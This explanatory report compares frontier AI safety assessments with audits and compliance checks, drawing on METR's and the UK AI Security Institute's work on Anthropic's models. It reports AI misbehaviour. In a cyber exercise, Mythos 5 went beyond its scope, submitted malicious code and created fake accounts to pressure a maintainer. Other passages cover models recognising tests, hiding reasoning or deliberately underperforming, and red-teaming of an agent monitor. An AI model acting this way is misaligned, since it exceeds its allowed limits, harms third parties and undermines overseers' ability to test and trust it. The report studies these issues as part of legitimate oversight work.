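# How Outside Safety Assessments of Frontier AI Differ from AI Audits, Performance Tests and Compliance Checks

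## What is assessed, against what, and by whom

Outside assessment of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI model, a product built on one, or the company behind it by people who do not work for that company. For example, an accountant might check how a company manages its AI projects, a statistician might calculate whether a hiring tool favours men over women, a testing firm might rank chatbots by their scores in mathematics and programming, and a biologist might probe whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. People in the field have called all of these "audits", so someone who hears that a system has passed an audit does not know what the auditor examined.

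In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report on how outsiders examine frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers of these models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Third-Party Assessments* covers only how outside assessors can support that process. It does not cover "broader AI auditing practices, general model performance evaluations ...", and it does not define these terms. Most of what the public knows as AI auditing falls into these excluded categories.

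The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one executive on the board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The companies whose models are assessed therefore also wrote the account of what assessment is for. That makes the account good evidence of what developers do or would accept. The Forum presents it as a description of emerging practice and does not claim to set standards. The companies' authorship also helps explain why the phrase "where appropriate" recurs so often.

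The Forum acknowledged that its categories may correspond to parts of older industries' standards for testing, verification and accrediting assessors, and it promised a later publication that would map one onto the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, shows no such mapping. A newer release, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, instead gives assessors a common scale for grading jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likened it to CVSS, the scale security engineers use to rate software flaws. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), other researchers came closer to the promised mapping by comparing developers' safety frameworks with international risk management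 standards, but those frameworks are distinct from the work of outside assessors.

In its letter *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to separate the testing that accompanies development and release from testing for conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets set requirements. The Forum wrote that the methods overlap but the goals differ. If that is right, nobody can identify the kind of assessment just by watching the test. The same questions put to the same model may help a developer choose safeguards or help a regulator decide whether the product may go on sale.

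The letter also gives a reason for treating frontier models separately. Software that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, and its risks are well understood, so a standard can state in advance what it must achieve. A general-purpose model is not limited to one kind of input or answer. This fairly explains why criteria for frontier models are hard to write, but it is a weaker reason for having none, and the Forum itself wants new guidance to extend the existing international standards.

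### Four words and their looser uses

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supplies definitions that the Forum did not. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that operate them. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment is the general term for an activity that includes evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

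Suppose a developer states that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. A laboratory that gives the model a set of virology questions and reports the share of correct answers has evaluated it. A reviewer who reruns the developer's own test to see whether it reproduces the published score has verified a claim. An auditor would also have to establish whether the test measures the danger or only textbook knowledge, who approved the release, and whether that person followed the company's policy. The auditor would then have to tell people who cannot check for themselves how far they can rely on the audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose grading this by levels of assurance.

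An evaluation can simply report a number, but an audit must compare it with something. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, defines an audit as using a baseline fixed beforehand, which can be a regulation, an organisation's own policy, a technical standard or a benchmark. He also requires auditors to work independently of the people they audit, though an internal audit department can meet this requirement. For *frontier* AI audits, Brundage and colleagues go further and require a third-party auditor with deep, secure access to non-public information.

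By these definitions, the Forum's assessments overlap with audits more than its distinction between the two suggests. The Forum's assessors may confirm a developer's own tests, test by other methods or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. They can also confirm the whole chain of reasoning from test results to the decision to release a model, including the criteria on which the developer accepted the remaining risk. That work already covers a good part of an audit, but it is narrower than what Brundage and colleagues propose. They would have auditors examine the entire company, and risks that range from cyberattacks and model theft to users' addiction to AI.

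Few people keep to any of these definitions. *AI assessments* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), notes that policy documents sometimes use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "benchmark testing" interchangeably, and that "audit" can be broad enough to include investigative journalism.

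The word's history, as Mökander tells it, partly explains this. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. It mainly provides reassurance. Since the 1950s, social scientists have used "audit study" to mean a field experiment, often designed to expose discrimination. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were similar except for their white-sounding or black-sounding names. The employers, who had neither invited the test nor opened any records, were 50% more likely to call back applicants with white-sounding names.

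AI auditing has inherited both traditions. Metaxa and colleagues, whom Mökander quotes, define an algorithm audit in the spirit of the résumé study, as systematically giving a system inputs and inferring how it works from its outputs. A certificate from an accounting firm belongs to the tradition of 1844. Because "audit" has no agreed meaning, outsiders can hardly check a company's claim that someone has audited its system.

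### Three ways to divide the field

EY and its partners sort assessments into three categories. A governance assessment examines whether a company has suitable policies, processes and staff for managing an AI system. A conformity assessment determines whether the system complies with laws, regulations, standards or other requirements. A performance assessment measures how well the system carries out its core functions, using measures such as accuracy, reliability and whether it discriminates.

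According to a footnote, these categories are not fully distinct. It gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An assessor who checks a company against this standard examines governance and conformity together. The overlap is more general, because governance and performance are things an assessor examines, while conformity is a relation between such a thing and a requirement. Any governance or performance assessment therefore becomes a conformity assessment once somebody has written the requirement down.

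Frontier safety testing fits EY's categories badly. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack measures ability, much as a performance test does, except that a high score indicates more risk. Comparing the score with a threshold in the developer's safety framework resembles a conformity check, but the developer wrote the rule itself. EY sells assessments to businesses, and its categories suit the questions a business adopting AI would ask.

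Another way to sort assessments is by the breadth of the question. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, arranges them from the most open inquiry to the most exact.

| Scope | What the assessor does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Searches for harms without a fixed list | Open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour; interviews with people whom a system may affect |
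| Structured | Works through a set list of harms | Human rights impact assessment |
| Focused | Investigates one harm, or checks a procedural requirement | Bias audit; conformity assessment under the EU AI Act |
| Specific | Applies one metric, benchmark or rule | Comparing the rates at which a tool selects different groups; checking a company's statement about its data practices |

A specific measurement can trigger a legal duty or a repair because it has a definite threshold, but it will miss any harm that nobody thought to specify. An exploratory inquiry may find that harm, but it has no standard method, so outsiders struggle to judge whether the assessor searched hard enough, and an institution that runs its own inquiry can avoid awkward subjects. In her talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen placed New York City's law on hiring software near the specific end of this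 range. She considered it good at producing figures that people can compare across organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

Frontier safety work spans Bogen's whole spectrum. An outside team that chooses its own methods to look for unknown dangers is towards the exploratory end, while one that repeats a single test because the score was close to a threshold is at the other end. The Forum's boundary therefore depends on the kind of risk and the kind of model, and has little to do with how open the question is.

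Mökander distinguishes audits by where the assessor looks for evidence. Technology-oriented audits test what a system puts out when it receives different inputs. Process-oriented audits examine how the company develops software, manages quality and governs itself. Technology-oriented audits can show, without the company's help, that a system treats two groups differently, but they are poor at finding the cause, which may be unrepresentative training data or careless testing before release. Process-oriented audits can uncover such causes, but Mökander warns, drawing on workplace safety, that they can become a box-ticking exercise and create a false sense of security. He concludes that a workable audit needs both approaches.

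Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view about frontier AI. They argue that risk arises from how software, computing hardware and a company's governance interact, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. A test of the public product would not cover an unreleased model.

### First, second and third parties

Conformity assessment has standard names for those who carry it out. A first party makes the product and checks its own work, as a developer's internal safety team does. A second party has an interest in the product as a user, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. A third party is independent of both, such as a laboratory with no stake in the sale.

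Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on how much control the organisation under examination has over the assessment and over how its results reach the public. Even a separate firm, if it is under contract, may have to accept limits on what it publishes and when. She places such a firm in the middle of her range, together with some internal audit teams, and places outsiders who may have no contract with the company at the top. The Forum also uses "third-party" broadly. Its open-ended assessments can involve a company's own staff, provided they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. It also counts outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use, and so help produce the evidence that someone else will have to judge.

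Brundage and colleagues report that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper draws its remedies largely by analogy with other professions: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, so in arguing for more auditing they are also promoting their employers' line of work.

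Bogen pointed out in her talk that researchers with no tie to a company can publish what they like without fear of retaliation, but they may lack the technical details needed to check the company's claims, or even to tell whether the data it provides are accurate.

### From the public product to the company's files

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rest on public information and on products that anyone can use. Engineers call this black-box access because the assessor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. It yields evidence about how a product behaves that the developer cannot suppress. But it cannot show under what conditions the developer ran its own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues expect this gap in evidence to widen, because companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and a capable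 model may deliberately do badly in a test.

A developer can also give the assessor documents on known weaknesses, or a version of the model with less safety training, without giving access to the model's internals. Testing such a version lets the assessor measure what the model is able to do rather than how readily it refuses, and the Forum says this version "may potentially be helpful". White-box access goes further and lets the assessor study the internals themselves, which include the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the computations that turn a question into an answer.

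Access to the company is separate from access to the model. For company access, Brundage and colleagues list governance records, information on training and how computing power is allocated, and interviews with staff. An assessor could have extensive access of one kind and none of the other, for example by reading all of a safety committee's minutes without access to the model. "Deep access" therefore means little unless it is clear what the assessor had access to.

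The two documents disagree most sharply over how much access to grant. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and weights. Brundage and colleagues want access in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it has to support. Both accept that leaks are a danger. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or by having AI tools summarise what the company cannot safely share. The harder question is who decides what is necessary. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer does. The EU's Digital Services Act, as Bogen describes it, already takes a different approach for very large online platforms. They must give their annual auditors unrestricted access to all the data the audit requires, which makes the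 audit's needs the minimum level of access rather than the maximum, as the Forum proposes.

### Five questions

EY and its partners say an assessment framework must define what to assess, how to assess it and who does the assessing. Access, payment and consequences vary so much between cases that they need separate attention. Five questions then distinguish assessments that share a name.

1. What does the assessor examine? It may be a model, a finished system, the system's effects on people or a company's procedures. In its letter to NIST the Forum insisted on the difference between a model and a system, since a deployed system adds safeguards that change its behaviour, and some risks appear only in a particular application.

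2. Against what criteria? A law, a standard, the company's own policy, a risk threshold and the scores of rival models are all in use. For severe risks the Forum also recommends a comparison with what people could already do by other means, such as a search engine or a textbook, so that the finding concerns the danger a model adds.

3. With what access? The answer limits which conclusions the assessor can support, however skilled the work.

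4. Who chooses and pays the assessor? The developer, a customer, a regulator and a charitable foundation have different reasons to want the work done, and different powers to end it.

5. What follows from the result? Auditors under the Digital Services Act must return one of three verdicts, "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and anything short of fully positive must come with recommendations and a timetable. In the Forum's account the findings inform the developer, who then decides. Bogen urges people to settle the consequences before an assessment begins, because she has seen organisations call a finding interesting and carry on as before.

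## Outside safety assessments of Anthropic's models

Anthropic develops the Claude models and publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists on its updates page five reviews of these reports, or of sections in them, between October 2025 and November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, has also tested Claude models. Anthropic holds a certificate for how it manages AI, but that concerns the company's procedures, whereas METR and the institute mainly examine what the models could do or might do. METR describes its working methods at length, so readers can follow an assessment from the first request for documents to the published conclusion.

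### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum describes a developer's own risk assessment as having two stages. First, staff test whether a model has a dangerous ability that crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework. If it does, they then add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can help at either stage, and the Forum sorts their work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

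Confirmation means checking the developer's work by the developer's own standards. The most direct method is replication, in which the assessor reruns the developer's test. Assessors seldom have time to rerun every test, so they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact wording of the questions and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often difficult to arrange. Replication can expose programming mistakes, biased scoring, or results that change when a question is reworded slightly. Some discrepancies will remain, because a frontier model may answer the same question differently each time.

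In a review of methods, the reviewer checks whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure, without doing any new testing. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Success might mean that the model could attack a real network, or only that it is good at puzzles. The reviewer also looks for tests that are too easy to give any warning, or so hard that they would miss a danger already present. This kind of review is most useful early, while staff can still change the design. It will not catch mistakes someone makes while running the test.

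In what the Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor examines the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. Common faults in these arguments are circular reasoning, selective use of evidence, and the assumption that a danger is absent because nobody has found it. Reviewers work from documents, which describe how safeguards are meant to operate, so they can miss a safeguard that fails in practice.

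To check robustness, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well a model does AI research by itself, and Apollo Research has tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works towards goals that its developers did not intend. If such tests support the developer's conclusion, that conclusion no longer depends on a single method. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, where skilled people try to get past the safeguards as a malicious user would. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks doing this to part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the outcome depends on the testers' skill and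 attackers may find better methods after release.

Supplementation adds knowledge or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a security professional might judge whether a model's hacking ability would make a difference in a real attack. Expertise matters more than independence here, because the outsider is helping with the developer's assessment rather than checking it.

The Forum suggests matching the effort to the danger. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below a threshold, while one near or above it might also benefit from robustness testing. This is sensible because qualified assessors are scarce, but the developer's own tests determine how far the model is from the threshold. If those tests place the model too far below it, the model will get less of the outside scrutiny that might have exposed the error.

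### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would work against the people who use them. Anthropic produced the report as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose.

Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine routes that Anthropic considered, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and distorting decisions inside a major government. Anthropic argued against all nine with three general claims about Claude Opus 4. The model was unreliable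 at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions.

METR had to judge whether the evidence supported these claims and the conclusion that Anthropic drew from them, so this was mainly a holistic review. The work started on 20 August with a draft. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a parallel review by another team at Anthropic, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous ability. The METR team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel and had permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

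METR also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to the company's thresholds. Another was that METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

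The list of assumptions proved useful on the question of the model's written reasoning. Models of this kind write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalised the model for writing down such intentions, it might have learned to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first said this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

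METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 was low, but it had three significant objections. The main one was to the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning. METR argued that this might be true of a complicated plot, but that a model could pursue a simple bad goal by something like instinct, without ever putting it into words. The model might likewise recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the company believed. METR also could not tell how Anthropic had worked out that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be too complex for the model. None of these objections changed METR's conclusion, because experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities made the danger unlikely, though limited abilities will no longer be a reason for reassurance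 as models become more capable.

METR was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors found an unwanted behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The behaviors were so frequent, surprising and easy to trigger that finding them showed little about whether Anthropic would notice a subtle one.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine and three. Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues in between. METR gives these numbers in a footnote, without which readers of the finished documents would underestimate how much the reviewers had found. Later reviews show this back-and-forth more openly. For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the 11 February text and another of a revision received on 3 March. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review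 of a section on automated research.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into successive models. For most of the assumptions on its list, it relied on statements from the company and one employee. This kind of review can catch an honest mistake, as it did with the training pressure, but a developer determined to deceive the reviewers could probably do so. On the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the review counts as a first-level audit.

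### The UK institute and a model that suspects a test

METR's worry that a model might recognise a test soon became more pressing. The UK AI Security Institute ran an alignment evaluation on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. Such an evaluation tests whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

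That figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. But if a model behaves well while it suspects a test, nobody can be sure that it would behave as well otherwise. The institute had access to a model before its public release, but even earlier access would not solve this problem.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, measures something else. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated tests with tools that read a model's internal states. It counted a transcript only if those readings connected the model's sense of being in a test with a concrete choice it made. By this stricter measure, the figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The objection from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness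 altered the model's choices, or in which direction. Readers therefore know that they should discount the good results, but not by how much.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, as an earlier test of a different model showed. In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately left on and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting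 it. No real-world harm followed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tried to find out why. They reproduced the exercise as a simulation, observed the model's behaviour, and asked it what it considered within scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

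Anthropic analysed the incident independently and published its account on the same day, 23 October. These separate analyses are close to what the Forum means by robustness, although the institute was partly investigating its own failure. The Forum defines security readiness as an assessor's ability to keep a developer's secrets. The incident adds to this, because an assessor that runs a highly capable model without safeguards also has to keep the model away from everyone else. The institute has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

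### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last and leave less time for testing. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had to examine the company's research as well as its models to find out how far the acceleration had gone.

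METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

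The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

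Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's estimate, which covers tasks with a clear measure of success. A model could improve quickly at those tasks and more slowly at open-ended work. The ratio also does not show what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

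At the same time, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its risk report that month, the company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

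The 1.9 and the 1.97 are easy to confuse. The 1.9 compares a recent period with an earlier one, whatever the reasons for the change, while Anthropic's August statement compared research that uses AI with the same research without it. So METR's headline figure does not by itself contradict the August report. The difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and what it wrote privately is a better reason to think that the public report understated the acceleration.

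METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR could publish its reading of the threshold, but Anthropic had the formal authority to decide whether it had been met.

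### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written notes that separate two jobs within assessments like these. The first is generating facts, for instance by testing whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. The second is analysing evidence, which means judging how much risk the available facts imply. He classes the UK institute's tests of dangerous abilities as fact generation and METR's review of the sabotage report as evidence analysis.

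Shlegeris finds it "pretty weird" that writers on auditing so often merge gathering evidence with judging overall risk, and he cites *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, as an example. He objects mainly because the two jobs seem to require very different skills. People who test a company's security by trying to break into its computers do not need to work for the organisation that judges the company's overall risk, and he sees little benefit if they do. It also takes several steps to get from any single test to the overall judgement. He suspects that in the most dangerous period outsiders should establish only a fairly small part of the relevant facts, and that companies will report the rest.

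Reviewing a company's evidence without also testing its models would leave analysts heavily reliant on what the company reports. METR's experience supports doing both. By pressing for more evidence, its reviewers discovered that Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was mistaken, and they knew what to ask for because METR also tests models. METR's earlier measurements of how long a task Claude could complete also informed its view of Opus 4's abilities.

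Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. She thinks evidence is missing, so outsiders should form hypotheses and look for inventive ways to test them, as scientists do. If she is right, an organisation that only analyses evidence will often find that nobody has collected the evidence it needs.

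METR has tried the combination on a larger scale in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Shlegeris classes the report as both fact generation and evidence analysis. His argument is most persuasive for specialised work with established methods, such as security testing. It is weaker where nobody yet knows what to measure, because the person who finds a gap in a safety argument is often best placed to design the test that would fill it.

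### Conclusions that rest on hidden facts

Some of METR's conclusions depend on information that is not public. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", although he does not mean it as a criticism and expects to choose another term. He applies the term when a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. If an assessor reports that a model solved a certain share of tasks, readers have to trust the assessor's honesty, but they can decide for themselves what the result implies. They have to trust its judgement as well if it relies on private information to conclude that things look fine. The private information may also be the assessor's own, such as test questions that it withholds so that developers cannot train models on them.

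In its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic made relatively small redactions, marked each one in the text and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR judged whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they were reasonably balanced against the public interest, and whether anything hidden affected its disagreements with the report. METR approved the redactions but also persuaded Anthropic to say more about the computing power behind Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it, because these were the only hidden details that mattered to its assessment.

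METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of their results. The report had no specific redactions for METR to judge, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the full results. By contrast, in its study of four companies, METR could state that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

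At the other extreme is the assessment of November 2026. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative for them. METR could say this because its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether findings depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz points out that readers cannot weigh this conclusion for themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

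Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is stronger here than in most assessments because, if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing details of what speeds it up could increase the danger. The reason is also commercially convenient, and outsiders cannot tell from the published text how much of each redaction serves safety and how much protects a lead over competitors.

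Cotra argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Companies would learn from one another's safety practices, which is hard to do in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. The public could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. These benefits are strongest for evidence about safeguards and incidents, where a competitor that copies what it reads makes the world safer, and weaker for details of how to train a model faster. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

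### Access by consent

METR and the UK institute could do this work because Anthropic let them. In September 2026, the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) report that this had never happened before. The institute later received a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the interruption was short. But in both cases, the company decided whether a government body could examine one of the world's most capable models before its release.

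Anthropic also expanded METR's access over the same months. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, but that it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site, adds that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. The November assessment showed that Anthropic can still make redactions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

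Anthropic's conditions for independence are that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is fairly well funded, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But its work requires access to models and records, and it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied access and free use of their models. A developer can therefore pressure an evaluator without paying it. Shlegeris agrees that this tension is concerning, and says that Redwood would mind losing its official relationships with developers but could survive it.

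Developers have reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

When a developer denies an assessor access, the assessor has to decide how to score what it cannot see. Shlegeris points out that if it makes its best guess, a company doing worse than expected benefits from staying silent. If it assumes the worst, its ratings are no longer believable estimates, and the company can tell its staff that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind trusted the ratings less as a result.

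Access also depends on what employees may tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

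The two accounts could both be partly true, since an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule during a conversation that is part of the job. But METR checks companies' claims partly by interviewing their staff in private, and in 2025 it had managed to interview only one person at Anthropic before it published. Whichever account of the three researchers is right, employees who think they could lose their jobs over such a conversation will be slower to volunteer.

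## The bias audit of hiring tools in New York City

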